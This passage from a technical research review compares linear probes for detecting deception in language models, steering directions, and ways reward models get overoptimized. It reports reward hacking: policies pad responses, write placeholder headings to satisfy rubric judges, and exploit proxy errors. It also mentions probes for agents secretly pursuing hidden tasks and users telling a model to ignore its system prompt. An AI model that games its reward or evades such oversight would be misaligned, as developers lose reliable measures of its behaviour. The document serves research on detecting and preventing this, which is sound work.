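| 9, 1 | Fisher | 0.92 | 0.09 |

When the answer feature is noisy, the Fisher direction gives it little weight and stays above chance, while the simpler difference in means falls below chance. When the answer feature has little noise, both fail, and the Fisher direction fails worse. The ally data can't show which case will be worse with rivals.

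Changing the data helps in both cases. If half of the training conversations are with rivals, the answer feature has the same average whether the true bit is 0 or 1, so neither estimator gives it any weight. Both probes have an AUROC of 0.76 with both allies and rivals if the truth feature has variance 1, and 0.59 if it has variance 9. They score lower with allies than the Fisher direction trained on allies alone, because they no longer use the shortcut.

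Variety may also explain why adding data had opposite effects in two studies. Goyal and colleagues added transcripts of one kind of lie, and transfer eventually fell. *Telling FIBS* trained probes on many families of falsehoods, with equal numbers from each family in the smaller training sets, and tested them on agents that secretly pursue a second task while doing ordinary work. For each of the three largest models tested, AUROC kept rising as the training set grew from 3,000 to about 153,000 transcripts. The studies differ in much else, including the models and the probes, so variety is only the most likely reason.

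More elaborate fitting did no harm in that setting either. On most of the larger models, four probe designs scored within 0.05 of each other. On Kimi K3, an average of linear probes from several layers scored 0.89, small neural networks in their place scored 0.94, and two designs that read more tokens and combined the layers scored 0.98.

Training on varied examples has limits, however. Hopkins and colleagues trained their lie detectors on several types of lie, but the detectors still did much worse on new types. A developer can't include examples of a kind of deception that nobody has thought of.

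On present evidence, narrow training data causes more of the failure than the choice of estimator. Training on more styles gave Kumar's probes AUROCs on unseen styles that were 0.22 and 0.50 higher than the clean probes' average over all eight styles. When studies directly compared logistic regression with the difference in means on fixed data, the average differences were mostly below 0.1, and the better estimator varied by study. But these figures come from different tests, and researchers tend to study repairs where a detector has failed badly.

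None of these studies varied both the strength of fitting and the variety of training data in one experiment. A researcher could train difference-in-means probes and logistic regression probes with several penalties on narrow data and on varied data of the same size, then test them all on a kind of deception that neither set contains. If the heavily fitted probes do worse than the simpler ones only after narrow training, varied data would be enough to fix the problem. If they still do worse after varied training, strong fitting is itself harmful.

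## Steering: the direction that detects best may not change behaviour best

A detector can succeed by picking up anything that accompanies deception in its data, such as traces of an instruction to lie. But steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations, changes the output as intended only if the model's later layers use that direction. Two directions can therefore detect deception equally well and differ widely in their effect on behaviour.

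### A direction that predicts well and does nothing

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) reports an extreme case. They fitted linear regressions that predict a person's year of birth from Llama-2-7B's activations at the person's name. To test a regression's direction, they took two people, replaced the first person's value along that direction with the second's, and checked whether the model's prediction of the first person's birth decade moved toward the second's.

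Without regularization, the regression fitted its data most closely, but the swap left the squared error between the predicted decade and the second person's decade at 13.7, the same as with no swap. With a well-chosen penalty, the error fell to 7.1, close to the 6.4 achieved by a direction trained directly on the results of swaps. The unregularized regression had put most of its weight on directions along which the activations barely vary and which hardly affect the output.

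Ordinary validation would have revealed this problem, because the unregularized regression also did worse on held-out people. The same problem occurred in a second experiment, on a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process, but validation would have missed it because the unregularized regression's held-out error was about a tenth of the regularized one's. Steering along the unregularized direction still had almost no effect on the output.

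These results favour moderate regularization over the simplest direction. As the penalty grows without limit, the regression's direction approaches the equivalent, for numerical targets, of the difference in means. In Llama-2-7B, penalties above the best value made the swaps less accurate.

### Steering toward truth

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) made the first well-known comparison on language models. They steered LLaMA-7B by shifting the outputs of 48 attention heads and tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Their main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by always answering "I have no comment".

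The unsteered model scored 30.5%. Steering with a random direction gave 31.2%, with the weights of a logistic regression probe 34.8%, and with the difference in means 42.3%. The researchers tuned the strength separately for each direction, so weak steering alone doesn't explain the probe's lower score. But the difference in means also disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary web text more than four times as much as the probe did (a divergence of 0.27 against 0.06), so the experiment doesn't show which direction would score higher if both disturbed those predictions equally.

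Marks and Tegmark tested steering on a kind of statement that none of their probes had trained on. They gave LLaMA-2 models claims about what Spanish words mean, shifted the activations at the end of each claim, and measured how far the model's answer moved between "TRUE" and "FALSE". An effect of 0 means no change, and an effect of 1 means the model labels false claims "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse. The table averages their results over four training sets, two about cities and two about numbers.

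| Model and intended change | Logistic regression | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters, false to true | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 13 billion parameters, true to false | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| 70 billion parameters, false to true | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 70 billion parameters, true to false | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The difference in means was much better at steering the smaller model, but only slightly better or equally good at steering the larger one. The probes classified the Spanish claims about equally well, so their accuracy did not predict the gap in steering.

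Part of the gap may come from how Marks and Tegmark set the strength. They made each push long enough to raise the probe's score from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. Along the difference in means, the push covers the full distance between the average activations for false and true statements, and along any other direction its length is that distance multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two directions. In the formality example, the push along the Fisher direction would be 0.74 times as long as the push along the difference in means.

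### Comparing directions at the same side effect

Sadeghi and Becker held the side effect constant by comparing steering directions at strengths that changed a model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. They also tested the whole range of directions between the Fisher direction and the difference in means by varying the regularization constant k. They used Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

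For both truthfulness and sentiment, detection worked best when k was about as large as the average variance within a class, or a few times larger. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out examples, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for detection was. For truthfulness, steering with k about equal to the average variance within a class had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference in means.

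For sentiment, however, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, and a direction between the two had 27% to 56% more effect. Much of that gain came from building the directions on one kind of text and testing them on another. When the texts matched, the gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. The advantage of the difference in means over probe directions also varies with the concept. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models toward admitting that they didn't know an answer, the probe direction produced about as many admissions as the difference in means in Qwen and Gemma, but fewer in Llama.

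Sometimes the choice of direction hardly matters because the directions are nearly the same. For compassion, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports average cosines of 0.98 and 0.99 between the logistic regression direction and the difference in means. For honesty, the average was 0.94 in a Llama model and 0.80 in a Qwen model, where the two classes overlapped more.

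### Three behaviours in one model

Bajwa and Poesio tested detection and steering together for three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained deception probes on the 306 pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. They trained high-stakes probes to distinguish situations with serious consequences, such as a failing dam, from ones like planning a park, and sycophancy probes to detect agreement with a professor's false claim. They included agreement with a professor who was right in 29% of the non-sycophantic examples, so that agreement alone would be a poor clue to sycophancy.

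The study compared difference-in-means probes with logistic regression probes. A probe could use the last token of a text or average over all its tokens. A third version of logistic regression, the attention probe, learned which tokens to weight most.

| Behaviour | Best detector on new data (AUROC) | Direction that moved the model's own judgement most |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Logistic regression, all tokens (0.722) | Difference in means |
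| High stakes | Logistic regression, all tokens (0.774) | Difference in means |
| Sycophancy | Difference in means, last token (0.879) | Attention probe |

The deception figure pools two test sets. In the first, which has 54 examples, only the system prompt determines whether a reply is deceptive, as in the training data. The difference in means was the best detector there, with an AUROC of 0.992. The second has 742 role-play examples, in which the honest and deceptive replies differ. Logistic regression was best on these, with an AUROC of only 0.706. Because the role-play examples make up 93% of the pool, they largely determine which method scores best overall.

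For high stakes, the training data were synthetic requests and the new data were real conversations. On the real conversations, the difference in means scored 0.737 and logistic regression scored 0.037 higher.

To measure steering, Bajwa and Poesio shifted the model's activations over a transcript without the behaviour and had the model answer whether the behaviour was present. They scaled the change in its answer so that 1 equals the normal difference between its answers for transcripts with and without the behaviour. At the strongest setting on the high-stakes conversations, the difference-in-means direction moved the answer by 1.34, compared with 0.68 for the attention probe's direction and 0.32 for ordinary logistic regression's.

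The effects on deception were weaker and less consistent. On role-play, steering along the difference in means at the strongest setting moved the answer toward "deceptive" by 0.35, but steering the opposite way also moved it toward "deceptive", by 0.12. On the 54 other examples, steering along the difference in means moved the answer by only 0.05.

Steering that changed the model's judgement of a transcript rarely changed what the model wrote. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated how strongly the steered replies showed the behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10. On the high-stakes conversations, steering with the difference in means raised the average rating only from 1.67 to 2.38, although it had moved the model's judgement by more than the normal difference. On the two deception sets, no direction changed the rating by more than 1.4 points. Steering had more effect on the writing on familiar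 high-stakes data, where the difference in means raised the rating from 4.08 to 7.54 and the other two directions raised it to about 5.3.

For sycophancy, the two measures gave opposite results. On new arithmetic questions, the attention probe moved the model's judgement most (0.77) but barely changed its replies. At medium strength, the difference in means raised the sycophancy rating from about 1 to 9.42 but moved the model's judgement the wrong way by 0.92. It also cut the coherence rating to 4.17 out of 10, and at double the strength coherence fell to 1. The best direction for steering sycophancy therefore depends on whether the developer wants to change the model's judgement or its replies.

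Bajwa and Poesio suspect that the sycophancy results reflect their data as much as the estimators. The replies follow a template and differ mainly in the last few words, so averaging over all tokens dilutes the difference. The attention probe could learn to concentrate on the answer. The last-token difference in means detected sycophancy best, but the researchers didn't steer with it.

They list other limits too. They chose the layers for both detection and steering by how well the difference in means performed, which slightly favours that method. They didn't check the judge's ratings against human ones, or test whether the sycophancy probes could tell flattery from justified agreement. They also only tried to induce behaviours. A safety team would usually want to suppress them, and a direction that induces a behaviour well may not suppress it equally well.

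### Vectors trained to change the output

The difference in means and the probe directions all come from telling two classes apart. A developer can instead train a steering vector directly, using gradient descent to adjust it until the steered model is likely to produce the desired responses.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared such vectors with simpler methods on two Gemma-2 models. Each method had to make the model work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to new instructions. The comparison used 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model, with 144 training examples per concept. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any of them is zero.

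The difference in means and a linear probe were almost equally good detectors, with average AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.940. In steering, the difference in means scored more than twice as high, at 0.239 versus 0.098.

Trained vectors' scores depended heavily on the training method. A vector trained at one fixed strength scored 0.026, the worst of all. ReFT-r1, which trains one vector for both detection and steering, scored 0.543 and detected about as well as the other two. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) then varied the strength at random during training and searched more widely for good settings. The table averages the scores from both studies over the same four combinations of model and layer.

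| Method | Steering score |
|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.894 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 0.720 |
| Vector trained on example responses, strength varied | 0.650 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Vector trained with BiPO | 0.192 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 |
| Vector trained on example responses, strength fixed | 0.026 |

RePS and BiPO both train on pairs of responses, one with the concept and one without. BiPO discourages the steered model from moving far from the original model. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect this is too restrictive for unusual concepts. The difference in means beat BiPO in three of the four combinations.

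Well-trained vectors thus clearly beat the difference in means on new prompts, so simple directions outperform probe weights but not all heavily fitted vectors. The size of the lead is less certain, because Wu, Yu and colleagues tried 72 settings for each trained method but took the difference-in-means scores from the earlier study. The test also changed the instructions but kept the same concept, so it didn't measure whether a vector trained to suppress one kind of lying would work on another.

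The score includes fluency, so the trained vectors didn't win by producing gibberish. But the score is a harmonic mean, which can hide a moderate loss. An answer with 2 points for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency scores 1.5, the same as an answer with 1 for the concept and 2 for each of the others. Stronger steering made every method in *AxBench* worse at following instructions, though ReFT-r1 included the concept best at any given level of instruction-following.

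*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual trained vectors can damage a model's writing at any useful strength because they alter every token of the prompt and the reply. The paper's alternative alters only a few prompt tokens and learns its strength along with its direction. It outperformed the usual trained vectors on *AxBench*.

Trained vectors can also resist attacks that defeat a written instruction. Wu, Yu and colleagues tried to suppress 20 rule-like behaviours in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model while users told it to ignore its system prompt. On a similar 0-to-2 scale, suppression scored 0.275 with an instruction at the start of the prompt and 0.734 with a RePS vector.

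Choosing a direction by detection alone can fail in other methods too. *AxBench* includes sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into thousands of features without using labels. Picking each concept's feature by its detection score (AUROC) gave a steering score of 0.157, slightly below the 0.165 from relying on the feature's existing description. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) matched features to labelled text and also required each feature to have a measurable effect on the output. Its best matches came close to the benchmark's LoRA fine-tuning score of 0.615.

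### What steering implies about detection

The difference in means is usually closer to something the model uses than the weights of a fitted probe are. This agrees with Belrose's worst-case argument for steering. The evidence is strongest for truthfulness, where the result holds across several models and when side effects are equal.

However, a direction can steer well without detecting the concept well. Marks and Tegmark also computed a difference in means between likely and unlikely text, ignoring whether it was true. In the 13-billion-parameter model, steering with this direction moved false Spanish claims toward "TRUE" by 0.70, more than the average for directions built from true and false statements. Yet probes trained on the same text did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements. Likely Spanish translations are nearly always true, so the steering test couldn't distinguish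 likelihood from truth. Similarly, Ying and colleagues found that directions specific to one kind of truth steered better than general ones, although a monitor needs a general one.

Steering can also create an effect that the model wouldn't normally produce. Emneby and colleagues cite a warning by Makelov and others that pushing activations to unnatural values can trigger pathways the network never otherwise uses. Emneby's team reduced this risk by swapping in values from real examples, but adding a fixed vector doesn't include that precaution.

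Mallen and colleagues suggest that a detector may hold up better on new data if it relies on what causes an outcome, which is a reason to expect directions that steer well to transfer well. In their quirky models, the difference in means also had more influence on the output than other probe directions. But its influence was fairly small in the middle layers, where it transferred best. In Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes test, the direction with the most influence on the model's judgement was not the best detector on new conversations. A developer who needs both a monitor and a steering vector can build a separate direction for each from the same examples, and should test the first on detection and the second on changing behaviour.

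## Reward models: fitting the scorer and training against it

Developers first fit a reward model to preferences, then train a language model to score well on it. Both steps are optimization, but the first can leave errors in the reward model, while the second changes which responses it scores, shifting them toward ones it overrates. A reward model can therefore fail while the language model trains against it, even if its developer fitted it with little optimization.

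The usual loss for one comparison between a chosen and a rejected response is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where r is the reward model's score and σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

Most reward models are pretrained language models with a new last layer that turns an activation into one score. Training only that layer would produce a logistic regression probe on differences between activations. Developers usually retrain the rest of the network too, which can cause the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues found in image networks.

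The simplest way to optimize against the finished scorer is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the language model, called the policy, so that it writes high-scoring responses more often.

An invented example shows how this exposes errors that ordinary tests miss. Suppose a reward model ranks responses perfectly, except that it mistakenly gives its top scores to the 1% that contain made-up citations. Only about 2% of random pairs include one of these responses, so the reward model still ranks about 98% of pairs correctly. But a set of 100 responses has a 63% chance of including one, and a set of 500 has a 99% chance, so best-of-500 sampling would almost always return a response with made-up citations.

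### Gold and proxy scorers

Human labels are too expensive for measuring this effect in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the policy's responses with the gold model.

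To measure how far the policy had moved, they used its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. For each response the new policy writes, take the log of how much more likely the new policy is to write it than the original was, then average. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 responses. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

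best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. α describes the early gain and β the later decline. In best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is 1.25, at about 1,400 responses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

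Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are bell-shaped, optimizing the proxy still raises the gold score, though by less than the proxy score. For the gold score to fall, the relationship between the two scores has to change. Gao and colleagues think it changes mainly because optimization moves the responses away from the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even after extra length stops helping.

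In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained policies to summarize online posts and measured how often the proxy agreed with a gold model about the policy's own responses. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the proxy's accuracy fell toward 50%, the level of guessing, as the policy moved away from its starting point. The proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward collapsed.

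### Larger scorers and more data

Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies held up better than smaller ones, so simpler scorers were not safer in their experiments. As the proxy grew, β shrank steadily and the gold score peaked higher. More preference data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

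A larger proxy starts from a larger pretrained network, so it differs in feature quality as well as parameter count. Comparing proxies of different sizes is therefore more like comparing weak and strong image networks than comparing two probes on the same activations. Training the same proxy for longer tests strong fitting more directly. Four passes over the data instead of one didn't change the gold score, while one pass over four times as much data raised it substantially. Malik and colleagues later found that more than one pass can improve a reward model's score on RewardBench 2, contrary to the usual advice to stop after one.

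Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simple model in which the true quality of each response is an independent draw from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the quality of any others. The best of 2M draws lies at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean, which limits the gain however hard the developer optimizes. The divergence K sets a second limit of √(2K) standard deviations. The achievable gain therefore grows like the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller.

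Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, with 0.6 billion parameters, the peak gold score in best-of-n sampling followed √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, with an R² of 0.992. A line in log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, but a line in M did much worse, at 0.571. Under the √(log M) rule, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. Under the same rule, a developer should let the policy move further from its starting point as the data grow, but only in proportion to log M. The researchers tested the rule with best-of-n sampling and a mathematical approximation of reinforcement learning, not with actual policy training or human preferences.

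More data can also do harm if it is too similar to the data already used. Ono and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 116,000, one per prompt, to 2.3 million by going through the same prompts 20 times. Beyond about a million comparisons, the proxy overfitted and the policies trained against it got worse. This supports the claim that transfer falls as fitting increases. Similarly, Goyal and colleagues' lie probes got worse as they added more transcripts of one kind of lie.

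### Scoring one response or comparing two

A discriminative reward model, the usual kind, takes one response and outputs a number. A generative reward model takes a prompt with two responses and an instruction to compare them, and predicts the letter "A" or "B" as the next word. It keeps the language model's original output layer, so it doesn't need a new scoring layer trained from random weights.

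In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds on the same 400,000 comparisons. The table shows each kind's accuracy on 1,000 held-out comparisons from the same source and on the older RewardBench, for Llama models with 8 and 3 billion parameters.

| Reward model | Familiar data, 8B | RewardBench, 8B | Familiar data, 3B | RewardBench, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 69.3% | 74.1% | 68.3% | 72.8% |
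| Discriminative, some weights frozen | 66.6% | 74.9% | 63.0% | 70.5% |
| Discriminative, with a text-generation loss | 72.7% | 77.4% | 65.6% | 71.2% |
| Generative | 66.8% | 80.0% | 65.3% | 78.8% |
| GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% | 70.6% | 83.6% |

At both sizes, the plain discriminative model does better on familiar data and the plain generative model does better on RewardBench. The discriminative lead is only 2.5 to 3 points on a test of 1,000 comparisons, so chance could account for much of it. The generative lead of about 6 points is less likely to be due to chance.

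Wang and colleagues suggest that the discriminative loss gives a stronger training signal and so makes overfitting easier. But unlike the discriminative model, the generative model takes both responses as input at once, which could help on new data however heavily the developer optimizes it. So although the reversal occurred in this experiment, its cause is uncertain.

GRAM received the most training of the models in the table. Before fitting it to preferences, the researchers trained it without labels to write pairs of responses to a prompt. It beat the plain discriminative model on both familiar and new data, so in this case the extra training helped on both.

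They also used label smoothing, which regularizes training by setting the target probability for the right answer at 0.9 instead of 1. Wang and colleagues show that this is equivalent to adding a penalty of 0.1 times the score difference to the preference loss. The loss is then lowest when the preferred response leads by 2.2 points, and widening the gap further raises it. Without smoothing, a larger lead always lowers the loss, as in unpenalized logistic regression. On the plain generative model, label smoothing alone raised RewardBench accuracy by less than one percentage point.

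### Rewording the same responses

Accuracy on RewardBench can depend on familiar wording. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) changed the benchmark's prompts and responses in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better, such as paraphrasing, adding typos or putting spaces around punctuation. They tested seven discriminative and three generative reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, and both kinds lost accuracy.

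In the benchmark's mathematics questions, the correct response always puts the final answer in a box and the incorrect one always puts it under a heading, so a reward model can identify the correct response by its format alone. When the researchers swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy dropped from above 95% to 73%.

They then trained a reward model with an extra penalty whenever it gave a response and its paraphrase different scores.

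| Type of question | Standard, original wording | Penalized, original wording | Standard, changed wording | Penalized, changed wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

Three of the four rows show a reversal. The exception is safety questions, where the penalized model lost less accuracy from the changes but was still less accurate than the standard model on both versions, so it would have been the worse choice for a developer who cared only about safety.

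Although the penalty used only paraphrases, it also reduced the losses from other changes. It helped in alignment too, where responses produced with the penalized reward model won up to 59% of comparisons against those produced with the standard one.

### Benchmark accuracy and the trained policy

A benchmark tests a reward model on fixed responses, while training pushes the policy toward responses the reward model overrates. Malik and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly with results in best-of-n sampling, which only selects among responses generated by the original model. For reinforcement learning, accuracy was useful but not enough to choose a reward model. The policy could do much worse if the reward model came from a different family of language models. A single ranking of reward models can't account for this effect, because it also depends on the policy.

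*R-Align* (2026) reports a sharper failure in a comparison of two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The researchers used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B, the policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and following instructions, but with the larger RRM-32B, its average test score collapsed. A generative design therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization.

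Size did help in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which compares reward models with up to 72 billion parameters. Training with the largest one gave the best chat responses, even after a correction for style. It also gave about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition than training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. With the smaller reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer responses. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores were generally better, but they didn't always produce better policies.

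Better benchmarks may narrow this gap. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models follow personal preferences. It reports that its scores correlate significantly better than those of other benchmarks with results from both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Cases like the one in *R-Align* can occur even when the correlation across many reward models is high, so a developer still has to check the policy during training.

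### Hiding part of the rubric

Some developers replace the reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to each prompt. Another language model, the judge, marks each criterion as satisfied or not, and the reward is the weighted share of satisfied criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B this way on medical prompts with about 30 criteria each, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on 1,000 other medical prompts with criteria written by physicians. Both the training judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the responses, and the stronger judge's grade served as the gold score.

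Both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In a second run, on science prompts, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak of 67.5%. Responses late in training were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which meet criteria about structure but add little content.

Nobody had fitted this judge to preference data for the task, but the curves have the same shape as those of Gao and colleagues. Training against a fixed scorer can therefore cause overoptimization even if the scorer was not heavily fitted.

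As a remedy, Yang and colleagues hide a random part of each rubric at every training step. The policy's 16 responses to a prompt are all scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the comparison between them fair. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns a reward only on steps that include that criterion.

Suppose one response leads the others by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first response and 1 for the second. The policy therefore gets a steadier signal for being better in several ways than for being much better in one. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

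The table shows the average gold score between steps 400 and 600, after the peak.

| Policy | Prompts | Full rubric | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Medical | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8B | Science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B | Medical | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 4B | Science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B | Medical | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7B | Science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

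Hiding criteria lowered reward on the training prompts by at most 0.6 points. It slowed the decline in gold score but didn't stop it. With half of the criteria hidden, the 8B policy's gold score on science still fell 16.4 points from its peak.

The medical gains are uncertain because almost every figure comes from a single training run. The 4B medical run with half of the criteria hidden had a gold score of 26.2% the first time and 23.1% when the researchers repeated it. The second score is no better than the score with the full rubric. The science gains at 8B are more than twice as large as this 3.1-point difference between runs.

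Hiding too many of the criteria removes the protection. With about 60% of them hidden, the 8B policy's medical score was 27.7%, slightly below its score with the full rubric. With the opposite approach, which gave more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most, the policy scored 27.0%.

Near-duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and hid whole groups, which raised the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain, for the 4B medical policy, is measured against the weaker of the two runs.

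A developer who can get occasional gold grades can stop training when those grades peak, which is simpler than hiding criteria. On the medical prompts, stopping the ordinary 8B run at its peak would have given 31.2%, more than the later average with any amount of hiding. Hiding criteria is more useful when the developer can't tell where the peak is.

### Ensembles

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and lowers the reward when they disagree. If three models score one response 9, 2 and 1 and another 4, 4 and 4, both average 4, but a penalty on disagreement favours the second. This helps if the models make different errors on unfamiliar responses, but not if they all overrate the same thing. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) found that policies still exploit these shared errors.

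Ono and colleagues compared one reward model with an ensemble of three smaller ones with a similar total size. They also tested their own method, SignCert-PO, which uses one reward model. For each response, it calculates how much the reward model's last-layer weights would have to change to move the response's score across the group's average. Responses that need only a small change have less influence on training, and those that need the smallest changes count in the opposite direction. The table shows how often a gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response.

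| Task and policy | Before training | One reward model | Ensemble of three | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| General instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
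| General instructions, Qwen 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

The ensemble was worse than a single reward model on every summary task. On general instructions, training against one reward model made the policy worse than no training at all. Training against the ensemble avoided most or all of that damage but barely improved the policy.

Splitting a fixed budget among three models makes each one smaller, and smaller reward models are easier to overoptimize. Size is only part of the explanation, because using larger members didn't fix the problem for Pythia 1B. Full-sized ensembles also take several times as much compute to train and run. However, in earlier work, Coste and colleagues (2024) found that ensembles reduced overoptimization in the gold-and-proxy set-up.

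SignCert-PO needs no extra reward models, but it still depends on the usual penalty for moving far from the original model. When the researchers made that penalty very small, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. They also tuned every method using the gold model, which a developer relying on a proxy wouldn't have.

The usual penalty isn't a complete solution either. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early and didn't raise the score at any given distance from the original model. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

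### Averaged weights and preserved features

Averaging the weights of several reward models gives a single model that takes no more compute to run than one of them. Errors that differ between the models partly cancel. *PIRA* (Xue, 2025) averaged versions of a reward model saved after one, two and three passes over the data. This raised average accuracy across six preference datasets by 0.2 to 1.2 points, depending on the language model. But versions from one training run have seen the same examples and may all have learned the same shortcut. The averaged model also produces only one score, so it lacks the warning an ensemble gives when its models' scores disagree.

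Changing the input made more difference. When Xue put an explicit instruction to evaluate the response before each example, the accuracy of the averaged models rose by another 3.6 to 4.8 points. PIRA, Xue's method, averages scores over several such instructions and over random changes to the last layer. In a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the gold reward rose and then fell with an ordinary reward model but kept rising with PIRA. Using six instructions takes six times as much computation, and the random changes add about 7% to the running time.

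A third approach tries to protect the hidden states, the activations inside the reward model, from damage during fitting. The developer keeps training the network to write text while it learns to score, so its features must stay useful for language. Wang and colleagues found that adding this text-generation loss raised the 8B discriminative model's accuracy by more than 3 points on both familiar data and RewardBench, but lowered the 3B model's accuracy by 2.7 and 1.6 points, respectively. A smaller network may have less room for both tasks, but they didn't test this.

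Freezing some of the weights is a cruder way to protect features. In the 8B model, it lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on familiar data but raised it by 0.8 points on RewardBench, so the lighter fitting did slightly better there. In the 3B model, it lowered accuracy on both.

### The same pattern as probes, or a related one?

When the responses stay fixed, reward models sometimes behave like the probes that lost their lead on new data. Wu and colleagues' rewording experiment is the clearest case because its two reward models differ mainly in a penalty that constrains one of them. As with probes, the reversal doesn't always happen, since the text-generation loss moved accuracy on familiar and new data in the same direction.

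Overoptimization during training is a related problem with a different cause. The policy causes the shift by moving toward whatever errors the scorer makes, and this can happen even when nobody has fitted the scorer to the task. A simple scorer offers no obvious protection. If chosen responses are longer on average, the difference in means between chosen and rejected responses includes length, so a policy can raise its score by writing more. None of these studies trained a policy against a difference-in-means scorer, so how quickly this would happen is unknown. Larger scorers mostly did better in the available comparisons by size.

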